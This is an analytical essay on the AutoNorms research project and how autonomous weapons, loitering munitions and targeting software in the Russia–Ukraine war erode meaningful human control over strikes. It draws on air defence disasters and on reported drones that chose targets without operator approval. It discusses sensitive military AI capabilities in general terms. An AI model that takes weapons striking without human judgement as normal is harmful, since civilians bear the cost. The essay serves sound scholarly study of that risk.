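# AutoNorms on drones, loitering munitions and AI in the Russia–Ukraine war

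## What AutoNorms studies and why weapons in use matter to it

AutoNorms was a research project at the University of Southern Denmark about autonomous weapons and the rules, written and unwritten, that states follow when they use force. It ran from August 2020 to July 2025 on a grant of about €1.5 million from the European Research Council. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics, led the team. They asked how building and using weapons that find or choose targets by themselves changes what states regard as acceptable human control. They studied six countries: China, France, India, Japan, Russia and the United States.

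Ukraine was not on the list, but the war became one of the project's most important cases after Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, eighteen months after the project began. Two colleagues did most of the work on the war with Bode. Anna Nadibaidze wrote her doctorate within the project on states' pursuit of artificial intelligence, with a focus on Russia (Center for War Studies, *Anna Nadibaidze*). Tom Watts, a scholar of remote warfare, told a British parliamentary committee that he was an associate researcher on the project from September 2020 to September 2022 (Watts, *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*). He continued to write with Bode afterwards. A successor project, HuMach, studies how people and machines share military decisions. It runs from August 2024 to July 2028 (Center for War Studies, *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction*, 2024), overlapping with AutoNorms for a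 year. Nadibaidze joined HuMach in August 2025.

### Terms

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets using sensor data without further human intervention. A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can stay over an area, detect a target and destroy it by flying into it. It is also an autonomous weapon system if no person has to approve the strike. When a person does have to approve it, manufacturers speak of a "human in the loop".

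*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) uses "in the loop" more strictly than is common, following a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. On this scale, a person is in the loop only if they deliberate about the target or pick it from a list. Someone who merely approves a target that software has already selected is "on the loop", a step further from the decision. Manufacturers generally call both arrangements "in the loop".

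Human control is the ability of people to understand, decide on and stop a particular use of force, and its quality can be high or merely formal. Bode and Watts examine two dimensions of it. The decision-making dimension is whether the operator has the time, information and understanding to judge a target and refuse it. The situational dimension is how tightly the weapon is limited in where, when and in what surroundings it may strike, and how well those conditions are known.

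Suppose a soldier launches a loitering munition towards a village near the front. Twenty minutes later, the software marks a truck on the soldier's screen and prompts the soldier for approval to strike. The picture is grainy, shells are landing nearby, and the truck will disappear under trees in a few seconds. The soldier has no other way to tell whether it carries ammunition or a family, and approves. There was a human in the loop, but the soldier did not really judge the target. If the commander had confined the munition to a stretch of trench that civilians had left weeks before, the soldier would have judged no better, but a mistake would have been much less likely to kill a family. The decision-making side of human control would still have been poor, but the situational side would have been a good deal better.

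### How use turns into a norm

A norm is a shared understanding of what is appropriate, whether social, legal or both. The word is descriptive here and does not imply approval. In an interview published by the European Research Council, Bode pointed out that slavery was once a norm (Ruigrok (2026), *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*).

Research on norms in international relations has mostly studied how they form in public, as diplomats state positions, argue, and negotiate a treaty or a declaration. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), Bode and Hendrik Huelss objected that this privileges deliberation over practice. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode developed the objection into a theory with three steps, on which most of the project's later work is based.

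States start using a technology long before diplomats discuss it. Landmines were in use for decades before any convention dealt with them. Weapons that detect and track targets automatically date back to at least the 1960s, but the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons in Geneva began in 2014.

During those years, engineers design consoles, instructors train crews, and crews run the equipment. This work gives the operator a particular role, and repetition makes that role look normal. Bode distinguishes this "normality" from "normativity", the sense that things ought to be so, and argues that practice produces both. Most of this practice happens out of public view, and nobody has to intend the result. *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (Bode 2025) describes the present norm on human control as unintentional, the product of small choices that various states made over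 decades.

Public debate then starts late, and the participants mostly do not question the existing role. Bode identifies three reactions among them. They ignore current practice, separate it from the "real" subject of future autonomous weapons, or praise it. Lord Astor of Hever made such a separation in the British Parliament in November 2014. He conceded that a few defensive systems such as Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, acquire targets without a human, but added that a human must still authorise the firing. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, reasoned this way in 2020. It judged that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control because they work within tight parameters, fire at munitions and let a human override them.

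A practice-based norm of this kind falls short of customary international law, which requires widespread and uniform practice that states accept as law. It is also harder to identify, and this is the theory's main difficulty, because militaries don't necessarily consider what they do proper. A crew may leave a decision to the computer because a missile is seconds away, without anyone thinking this a good way to use force in general. Bode's evidence that habit led to acceptance is largely the lack of scrutiny once debate began. This is suggestive, but states have other reasons to keep quiet about their weapons, especially secrecy, and some may sincerely believe that a gun for shooting down missiles raises different questions from a weapon that targets people.

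### The air defence study

The most detailed early evidence comes from Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, in service with at least sixty states, using manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press. They then examined five disasters: the downing of airliners over the Persian Gulf in 1988, eastern Ukraine in 2014 and Tehran in 2020, and two American strikes on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003.

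An air defence system consists of radars, a computer that processes their data, and launchers. In manual mode, the operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the computer detects objects, sorts them into threats and non-threats, ranks them and can fire, while the operator supervises. Bode and Watts found that successive upgrades had shifted more of this work to the computer, until in many engagements the operator only approved its output or vetoed it in time. Sources report that five of the short-range systems, including the Russian Pantsir-S1, take around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. They give nine to ten seconds for the Russian S-400, which can engage up to 36 targets at once.

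Those figures describe the machine working in automatic mode. Bode and Watts use them as a proxy for how little room a person has to act. They did not time any operators, and the rules of engagement that crews work under are mostly secret. They call the catalogue entries indicative, not definite. The catalogue documents fairly well the direction in which design has moved. The disasters are better evidence of what happens to people operating such systems, especially the American ones, where official inquiries examined what the crews did. But it remains uncertain how much control the launcher's operators had when the airliner was shot down over Ukraine in 2014.

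In 2003 the US Army used the American Patriot system, largely in automatic mode, to defend against ballistic missiles. In late March its software classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. The crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer but got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, so they fired. Later, a Patriot battery locked onto an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy's and attacked it. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen and accounted for two of the system's eleven engagements in the campaign.

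The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to hold their fire, and the British Ministry of Defence found that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. In the years before the war, the army had cut back both training and the experience level of crews because it was confident in the automatic mode. Engineers knew that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, and exercises had exposed the weakness of the friend-or-foe query, but the crews didn't know enough to allow for either. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. US law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such systems fire since 1987, but John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who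 worked on the Patriot for many years, argued that the army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The Patriot case supports the claim that formal approval can mean almost nothing in practice. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the British inquiry also listed faults that had little to do with the operator's trust, including the Tornado's own friend-or-foe equipment and the battery's isolation from other units. Automation bias also does not fit every disaster in the study. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. The ship's computer displayed the airliner's altitude correctly, but the crew misread it and took the climbing plane for a descending fighter. Bode and Watts attribute both kinds of error to the complexity of the job that automation leaves to people. Operators have little to do for long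 stretches, then have moments to check the output of a process they have not been following. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to refute because it covers both too much trust and too little.

All five cases are failures. Bode told Ruigrok that such crises prompted people to speak up and produced more reports, which is a good reason to study them, but they show only how human control breaks down, not how often. Armies did react to the failures. After 2003, Patriot crews needed specific authorisation from the Air Force before engaging, a change that, in Hawley's judgement, "took Patriot out of the fight". Bode and Watts count such measures as tactical adjustments, since no state asked whether the automation itself had gone too far. A sceptic could instead read the new rule as a sign that the US military did not regard the operator's reduced role as appropriate, at least after Patriot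 had killed allies.

In the same interview, in April 2026, Bode said that human supervisors sometimes have as little as ten seconds to decide, hardly enough to verify a target independently. She was speaking of supervisors who receive a yes-or-no recommendation from systems such as air defence, though people now quote figures like this about AI in war generally. The Patriot crew had six times as long and still got it wrong. Supervisors also need to know what the machine is bad at, and extra time does not give them that knowledge. Bode has since put more weight on this side of the problem. In remarks at the United Nations in June 2026, she called human agency, the capacity to act intentionally and affect outcomes, an under-recognised part of control (Bode, 2026).

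The project's overall finding generalises from this material and later studies. CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, the official summary of results up to January 2025, describes an emerging norm that gives humans a reduced role in specific decisions to use force and treats that role as "appropriate" and "normal". The reduced role is better supported than the claim that it is accepted as appropriate, which is an inference with the weakness already described. If that inference is right, it also offers some hope, because states could rebuild the norm by changing what they do. According to CORDIS, a small follow-on project, AutoPractices, set out to try this from the bottom up.

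### Why the war in Ukraine is a hard test

Air defence is an easy case for the theory. The weapons mostly stay near what they protect and fire at aircraft and missiles. An incoming missile leaves a person almost no time to react, so most people would expect a reduced human role. Loitering munitions and attack drones, by contrast, move over wider areas, can search for and attack vehicles and soldiers on the ground, and may do so where civilians live. Often no missile is seconds away, so an operator could in principle wait, look again or call off the strike. If the human role shrinks here too, the speed of the threat cannot be the whole explanation, and the claim about a general norm becomes much stronger.

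These weapons have also been used far more in this war than in any earlier conflict. Both sides use loitering munitions, and each can watch and copy the other. If routine use makes a particular human role seem normal, this should happen here sooner than almost anywhere else.

Other features of the war count against the theory. Air defence crews settled into their role over decades, out of public view and before anyone was arguing about autonomous weapons. By February 2022 diplomats had been arguing about them for eight years, and journalists, manufacturers and the armies have publicised drone warfare in Ukraine incessantly. A norm that depends on going unnoticed should be harder to establish in these conditions. When an army is fighting for survival, it is also harder to infer what it approves of from what it does. A unit that lets a drone finish its attack alone because jamming has cut the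 radio link may regard this as a stopgap, and want a person back in charge as soon as the link holds.

Human control over strikes is also hard to observe. Wreckage and strike videos rarely show whether a person approved the target, let alone whether that person could have judged it. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate to buyers what their software does and to play it down to the United Nations. There are reports of strikes without human approval, but even a confirmed one would show a practice, not yet a norm. To identify a norm, researchers would have to know how armies and governments treat such strikes afterwards. If they write such strikes into training and procurement without comment, that would considerably strengthen Bode's account. If they hide them, excuse them as emergencies or tighten the rules in response, the older expectation that a person decides still has some influence.

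## How Russian claims about AI compare with the evidence

Russian leaders promoted intelligent weapons for years before the invasion. In May 2021 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that Russia had begun mass-producing "combat robots capable of fighting on their own". That November President Vladimir Putin said that the country had more than 2,000 drones in service, some with AI. In January 2022 *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) described Russia's leadership as strongly interested in the technology. The invasion a month later began to provide evidence of what Russia could field.

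Nadibaidze (2023), in *La guerre « low-tech » de la Russie contre l'Ukraine*, compared Russian claims about AI with the weapons used in Ukraine. The essay appeared in French in the journal Le Rubicon on 3 March 2023, and the Canadian Network for Strategic Analysis carried it in English. Its full French title describes the low-tech war as having discredited Russia's story of military modernisation. She found that Russian drones in Ukraine had so far shown limited autonomy and little AI. The Iranian-designed Shahed drones, for example, seemed to have neither sensors nor software for recognising targets.

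Her first example is Marker, a ground robot. On 29 January 2023 Dmitry Rogozin, a former head of the Russian space agency who was then leading a group of military advisers, said that the armed forces would soon test four Markers in Ukraine. He added that the robots would automatically detect and target Abrams and Leopard tanks once Ukraine received them. State media had earlier reported a trial in which Marker patrolled around a spaceport in a "fully autonomous" navigation mode, which is much easier than identifying a tank on a battlefield.

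Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, promoted the Lancet loitering munition as "highly autonomous" and able to find and destroy a target independently. Nadibaidze acknowledged that the Lancet's cameras and sensors might make this possible, but cited the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's point that outsiders can hardly verify whether any weapon has attacked in a fully autonomous mode. State media also said the POM-3 anti-personnel mine had a "nanobrain", and the manufacturer's representatives said it could tell soldiers from civilians. Two experts she cited, Toby Walsh and Lauren Kahn, thought this was highly unlikely to be technically possible.

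The evidence against these claims varies in strength. The claim about the mine is implausible on its face. Rogozin's was a forecast that nobody could check yet. She could show only that nobody had confirmed the advertising for the Lancet. She relied on official statements, press reports and other analysts, and did not examine weapons herself. This is enough to conclude that Russia had not demonstrated the army it advertised, but not that the Lancet lacked an autonomous mode.

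### What the claims were for

Nadibaidze sees two purposes in such statements. One is to present Russia as a great power, most likely to Russians. Putin often says that the country's robotic and high-precision weapons have no equivalent abroad, and he kept saying so after the invasion had exposed the army's problems. In December 2022 he told the defence ministry's board that the most effective weapons work "quickly and almost in an automatic mode", and that funding was unlimited. It helps that the term "AI" is vague, because officials can attach it to almost any weapon without explaining what the software does. Nadibaidze concedes that it is unclear how far the Russian population believes these claims.

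Her 2022 article on great power identity found a similar concern in Russian diplomacy. She read Russia's statements to the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2022 and argued that its self-image guided its position in two ways. Russia wants to promote a world with several centres of power, and it wants to be recognised as an equal participant in world affairs. This would help explain why Russia has been one of the most active participants in the talks even though it opposes their main goal, new regulation. Her later article offers a reason why the story about AI persisted despite the evidence against it. She argues that a state can never be certain that others see it as it sees itself, so its leaders have to keep asserting the identity they want recognised.

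However, identity is hard to separate from practical motives. A government developing autonomous weapons has reason to oppose a ban however it sees its own status, and arms companies want customers. In October 2022, Rostec's chief executive, Sergey Chemezov, said the company could supply its loitering munitions in the required amounts "if there is an order" from the defence ministry, which reads more like a sales pitch than a statement about Russia's place in the world.

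The other purpose is to present Russian strikes as precise and therefore lawful. In April 2022 Shoigu said that AI elements had made the targeting of Kalibr and Kinzhal missiles more efficient. In July Kalibr missiles killed more than 20 civilians in Vinnytsia. A month later the head of the ministry's new AI department said that more intelligent weapons would mean fewer losses. Russian diplomats also argued at the United Nations that summer that autonomous weapons feel no panic or desire for revenge, and that their accuracy can reduce harm to civilians. The claim about the POM-3 also serves this purpose, since a mine that spared civilians would answer the main objection to anti-personnel mines. An international treaty bans these mines, but Russia has not joined it.

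Nadibaidze responds by citing attacks on apartment buildings, schools and shopping malls. This argument is stronger than her argument about capabilities because it does not depend on how good the software is. Deliberately firing a missile at a shopping mall is unlawful even if the missile is perfectly accurate.

### The KUB dispute

Most of the exaggeration about the KUB came from the press. ZALA Aero, a subsidiary of the arms maker Kalashnikov, produces this small loitering munition as well as the Lancet. After photographs of a KUB in Kyiv emerged in March 2022, the magazine WIRED ran a story about a Russian "killer drone" whose maker claimed it could identify targets using AI. The article said it was unclear whether Russia had used the drone in this way, but other outlets repeated the story without that caveat.

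For *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* (2022), Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, went back to the company's documents. The AI claim had two main sources. One was a press release about ZALA's image-recognition software, which advertises the software to industry and agriculture and never mentions the KUB. The other was the KUB's 2019 announcement, which says that the operator enters the target's coordinates manually or the drone acquires them from its "payload targeting image". The quoted phrase could refer to AI, but it could equally refer to an operator selecting a target on live video. A Rostec executive had compared the KUB to an Israeli drone, the Orbiter 1K, which works in the second way.

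Allen thought it possible but doubtful that the KUB had received an AI upgrade before the war. Nadibaidze found no Russian source claiming it could select or attack targets autonomously. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions and found references to AI for only two, the Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2.

Allen argues partly from Kalashnikov's silence. The company had bragged about the KUB's use in Ukraine and talked openly about wanting to build AI-controlled weapons, so it was unlikely to keep quiet if it had succeeded. This is good reasoning about a company that advertises everything it can, and it settles the matter about as well as public documents could in 2022. But it doesn't help with the Lancet, which Kalashnikov did advertise as "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". Allen noted that Russia had flown the Lancet by remote control in Syria, but he expected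 that jamming would tempt Russia to switch on the autonomous mode if the mode worked as advertised. Such a mode would be a latent capability, an ability to strike without human approval in a weapon that is said to be operated with approval.

### Exaggerated autonomy and eroding control

Nadibaidze, Bode and Watts all distrust manufacturers. Nadibaidze cautions against believing that autonomous weapons have become a constant part of the battlefield, while Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have already reduced people's control over specific strikes. Nadibaidze has worked with both, helping them with Russian-language sources and commenting on their drafts. She and Bode had already written a post for the AutoNorms website in April 2022 that challenged expectations about AI and drones in the invasion.

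Both warnings can be true, because manufacturers can overstate both the weapon's capabilities and the operator's role. The Lancet's software may be worse than advertised, and a person's approval of its strikes may still be a formality. Human control can also be lost without AI in the modern sense. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, searches for radar signals and can attack their source without further approval. Bode and Watts accept that loitering munitions in service used AI only "to a very limited extent", but their argument does not depend on the use of AI.

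Still, the Russian weapons of early 2023 are weak evidence for Bode and Watts's warning. If a KUB operator picks a vehicle from the video and the drone only tracks it, the drone has taken over some of the flying, but the operator still chooses the target. There was little public information about how well the operator could judge the target. Bode and Watts themselves write that gaps in the data fundamentally limit what can be known about the quality of control. For Russia in early 2023, Nadibaidze's warning was better supported than theirs.

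### Russian weapons since 2023

Her essay described the situation "so far", and that situation soon began to change. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, dates Russia's first use of drones with machine vision to the Lancet-3 in mid to late 2023. The Lancet-3 was already flying in Ukraine when Nadibaidze wrote, so the institute must mean an upgraded version. Machine vision lets a drone home in on its target after jamming has cut the link to the operator. The institute judged in June 2025 that such drones still relied on people to distinguish targets.

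The evidence for even this modest upgrade is limited. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, nothing beyond promotional videos and Russian media reports confirmed the AI in the 2023 Lancets, and operators still flew them manually. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Merlin Hipp, whose German company develops targeting software with Ukraine, said that data collected from ZALA's loitering munitions showed their AI "getting better and better". This is closer to physical evidence than promotional material is, but Hipp sells a competing technology and gave no measurements. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said in the same article that Russian operators still had to determine the target, although drones were increasingly able to pursue it afterwards.

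The essay's forecast has proved less accurate than its description. Nadibaidze expected sanctions, a weak economy and the departure of computer specialists to widen the gap between Russian claims and Russian capabilities. But Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* reports that Russian "AI sovereignty" depends on smuggled Western hardware, and that Russia is fielding AI-capable weapons despite the sanctions. Nadibaidze was right to doubt that the technology was home-grown, but wrong to expect that a country without its own advanced chips would fall further behind in weapons.

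By April 2026 the assessment had changed considerably. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concluded that Russia was moving gradually towards autonomous decisions, especially near the front line. The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* (2026) described her as claiming that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

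### The Zaporizhzhia drone

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. The original report, a late-August New York Times article titled *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), drew on Ukrainian commanders, the forensic team that examined the debris, and outside drone experts. By their account, people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar told the newspaper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

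Ukrainian investigators who examined debris from this attack and others in the city found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and no antennas. Officials said they could read the memory in the fatal drone's computer because it was unencrypted. They said it contained terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

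The computer is the weakest evidence. Nvidia confirmed the model from photographs of debris from two drones that officials had presented to reporters, neither of which was necessarily the one that killed three people. The part costs a few hundred dollars and has turned up in several types of Russian weapon. It could just as well run navigation software, or software that homes in on a target after a pilot has picked it.

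The missing antennas matter more, because without a radio link nobody could have approved the final choice or called it off. But a drone flying to fixed coordinates needs no antenna either, so the case for autonomous targeting rests on the code. The code can support that case, but only the Ukrainian side is reported to have examined it. Even a correct reading would show what the drone could do, not what its software did in the last seconds of the flight. The drone hit a wall, so its target is inferred from the list of objects it could recognise. A log of what the camera detected would be better evidence, but Kramer does not mention one.

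If the officials read the code correctly, this was an autonomous weapon system. People still played a large part in the attack. They chose the petrol station, and air defence officials say Russia has repeatedly sent these drones at pumps and tanks. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, called the weapon "a preprogrammed tool" that had been trained in virtual reality to track specific objects. In 2022 Allen considered the shortage of realistic training images a major obstacle to AI targeting. Propane tanks stand still and look much alike, so simulated images may well be good enough to train a drone to recognise them. That would make the task far easier than recognising a camouflaged Leopard. The strike does not show that Russia can do what Rogozin promised for Marker.

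Some of the coverage went further than the evidence, much as it had with the KUB. Ruberry (2026) used the strongest description in its headline, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey, two scholars of military ethics and law, wrote in Asia Times that the drone used AI "to decide where and when to strike", although they also said it had been programmed to fly to the petrol station. Nadibaidze's advice to compare claims with practice still applies. But this time physical evidence supports the underlying report, and her description of a force with little autonomy no longer fits everything Russia flies.

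Russian claims have also become a worse guide. Russia has grown increasingly silent about its military AI since 2022, according to Euromaidan Press. Allen could infer something from Kalashnikov's failure to mention AI because the company was boasting about everything else. Analysts can infer very little from such omissions now that Russia has stopped boasting. The evidence about the Zaporizhzhia drones came instead from debris that Ukrainians collected after the attacks.

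## Whether the war has weakened the expectation of human control

In May 2023 Bode and Watts wrote that the war in Ukraine might further reduce the human operator's role in decisions to strike, or eliminate it. They also thought the spread of loitering munitions had already helped make a weaker human role seem normal, perhaps unintentionally. Armies were automating more of the targeting process, and it was often unclear how much control operators still had.

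They based the prediction partly on the weapons, many of which seemed to have a latent capability to strike without approval. In a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) a month later, Bode and Watts quoted the head of AeroVironment, whose Switchblade munitions the United States had sent to Ukraine. He said the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

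They also relied on statements by Ukrainians. In January 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, called using loitering munitions without a human in the loop "a logical and inevitable next step". Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar said, "We have not crossed this line yet", and stressed the "yet". Both quotations come from a single news story, which is thin evidence about an army. Fedorov described a step in a technical programme, while Honchar's reference to a line suggests that he still thought crossing it would matter.

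### Jamming, manpower and the last stretch of flight

A pilot steers a small attack drone by watching its video over a radio link, and jamming often cuts that link as the drone nears its target. To work around this, the pilot can pick a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still clear. Software then locks onto the vehicle, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025). She reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, so a unit could often do with one or two drones what had taken eight or nine. These are round numbers, and some of her sources sell the technology, but even half the improvement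 would explain why units want it.

With this kind of software the pilot still chooses the target, but may lose the chance to call off the attack. Bondar writes that the distance at which software can recognise a target had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in about eleven seconds and a kilometre in 36. If the link fails just after the software locks on, nobody can react if an ambulance pulls up beside the target in that time.

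A drone that chooses its own target searches the area it is sent to, compares its camera images with the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise, and attacks a match without anyone having looked at that particular target. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, considers the gap between these drones and those whose pilot chooses the target narrower than policymakers like to admit, because the piloted drones can already navigate, keep going under jamming and finish the strike. That is probably right about the engineering, but the difference for human control is large, because no pilot judges the target.

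The shortage of soldiers is a weaker reason for taking this further step. Bondar found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace people in direct combat, since Russia has far more troops. But an army can move its soldiers out of danger and still leave the decisions to them. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people operated the machines remotely. The shortage becomes a reason to let machines decide only once remote pilots are scarce too. Software also makes pilots easier to train, because soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Half an hour may be enough to learn the controls, but it is unlikely to teach soldiers what the software tends to mistake for a tank. The Patriot crews lacked that sort of knowledge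 in 2003.

Bondar concluded in 2025 that autonomy in Ukraine was partial. Software took over particular functions but typically did not find, select and attack a target by itself, and people decided whether to engage. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. She also found that Ukrainians often call any uncrewed system "autonomous", so a Ukrainian claim about autonomous drones may mean much less than it seems to.

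Automation has since spread. *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (Newser, 2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes drones on both sides that sometimes complete the last seconds of an attack alone. In June 2026, *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) described interceptors that automate 95 percent of the work of bringing down a Shahed. These interceptors attack other drones, so they belong with the easier case of air defence. That December, *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (Militarnyi, 2026) announced the first "AI-controlled" mission by a ground robot, but the system being tested was for navigation. None of this contradicts Bondar's finding that people still decided whom to attack.

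### Reports of drones that chose their own targets

Other reports do contradict it. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, is based on an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026), he described a one-time test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He said ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a designated area and switched to what he called "Terminator mode". They then searched for and attacked targets with no video feed or other connection to an operator, and killed Russian soldiers.

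Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to around mid-2024. SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the summer of 2023 better, since Russia was attacking Chasiv Yar by mid-2024. The claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. Unlike in Zaporizhzhia, investigators have no debris to examine. The attacking drones sent no video, so knowledge of the deaths must have come from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone. However, Kokhanovskyy was describing something his own government says it does not do, which would be an odd claim to make up.

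If the test happened, it may not have been the first of its kind. Marton notes in *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine* that similar strikes on vehicles had already been reported in 2023 and could have killed soldiers inside. United Nations experts had also reported that Turkish Kargu-2 munitions attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without needing a data link. The manufacturer denied this, but Bode and Watts point out that it had earlier advertised an autonomous mode.

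Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and that it has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans fully autonomous targeting of people in the final stage of an attack. But officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing with defence companies how to loosen the rules.

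Fedorov, by then defence minister, told Kramer in *Enter the killer robots*, published in May 2026, "Autonomous weapons are the new nuclear weapons." He expected machines to make lethal decisions someday, but his aides said that for now the technology mostly identified equipment, not soldiers. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him in July. At the end of that month, Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that a drone which chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot had been tested in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea. The drone was not in mass production.

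This is better evidence than Kokhanovskyy's account, because Fedorov had run the ministry until that month. But Kramer reports no dates, targets or casualties, and Fedorov named this weapon among the technologies he might work on if he moved to the private sector. A third report, *Ukraine planned 1,000 AI-guided drones a night to shut Moscow airports* (Thomas, 2026), is weaker. It relays an article in The Atlantic in which two anonymous sources described drones that could identify targets despite jamming. A presidential official denied that the project existed.

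Kramer's reporting gives little sign that Fedorov was dismissed because of his ideas about autonomy. The generals who clashed with him defended infantry and armoured assaults and thought him naive about trench warfare. Contractors had lost business, and Zelensky may have feared a rival. None of Kramer's sources in the army objects to machines choosing whom to kill. In a poll, 72 percent of Ukrainians opposed the dismissal, but this is not evidence of their views on autonomous weapons. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Fedorov launched a venture in September to replace people on the battlefield.

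The first half of the 2023 prediction has held up fairly well. Ukraine appears to have tested weapons that choose targets without an operator, but not to have adopted them widely. The evidence on whether this has come to seem normal is mixed. Ukraine's ban on such strikes and its silence about tests are some evidence that it still sees something wrong with them, although military secrecy and the opinion of foreign donors could also explain the silence. The talks about loosening the ban are the best evidence that the expectation of human control is weakening, because they concern the rule itself.

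People can also lose control while approving every strike. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), Nadibaidze, Bode and Qiaochu Zhang reviewed software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets or courses of action to commanders. A person formally decides, but may have too little time or knowledge to question the suggestion, much like the Patriot crews. Ukraine uses a good deal of software that could inform such decisions. Bondar describes a tool called Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian messages, and she estimates that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in sound and text analysis. In May 2026 Fedorov said that Ukraine was working with the American company Palantir on systems to process intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia. Such software may well improve decisions, since no staff could read all those messages, but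 any harm it does to human control would not show up in a count of strikes made without human approval.

### Objections to the argument about norms

A critic could accept all these reports and still deny that a norm has changed, because armies do many things in an emergency that they would not defend in peacetime. According to Bode's theory, repetition can make even an emergency measure look normal, which explains how use could lead to acceptance but doesn't show that it has. Bode and Watts themselves call real-time human assessment of each target "the current standard" and ask states to retain it. They can consistently say that the standard formally remains while the quality of assessment declines, but the evidence for this has to come from how operators work, which outsiders know least about. The emergency objection does not apply to Fedorov, however, who presented autonomous weapons as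 the permanent basis of national security.

Another objection is that the law of war does not expressly require a person to approve each strike. It does oblige attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions, and Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that these duties call for human judgement. Bode and Watts can accept that the law lacks an express requirement with little damage to their argument. They describe a social norm, and they want a treaty because specific binding rules are missing.

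Ukrainians have a more urgent objection. The drone maker Oleksiy Babenko told a gathering of arms makers in Kyiv that robots might kill people in 50 years, but that the alternative was worse because "the Russians will kill us in a year". The Wall Street Journal reported the remark in an article reproduced in *AI in warfare* (2026). Bode and Watts do not address this argument in their ICRC post or in the conclusions of *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. The post mentions armies seeking "a perceived battlefield advantage", a phrase that poorly describes a country that fears for its survival.

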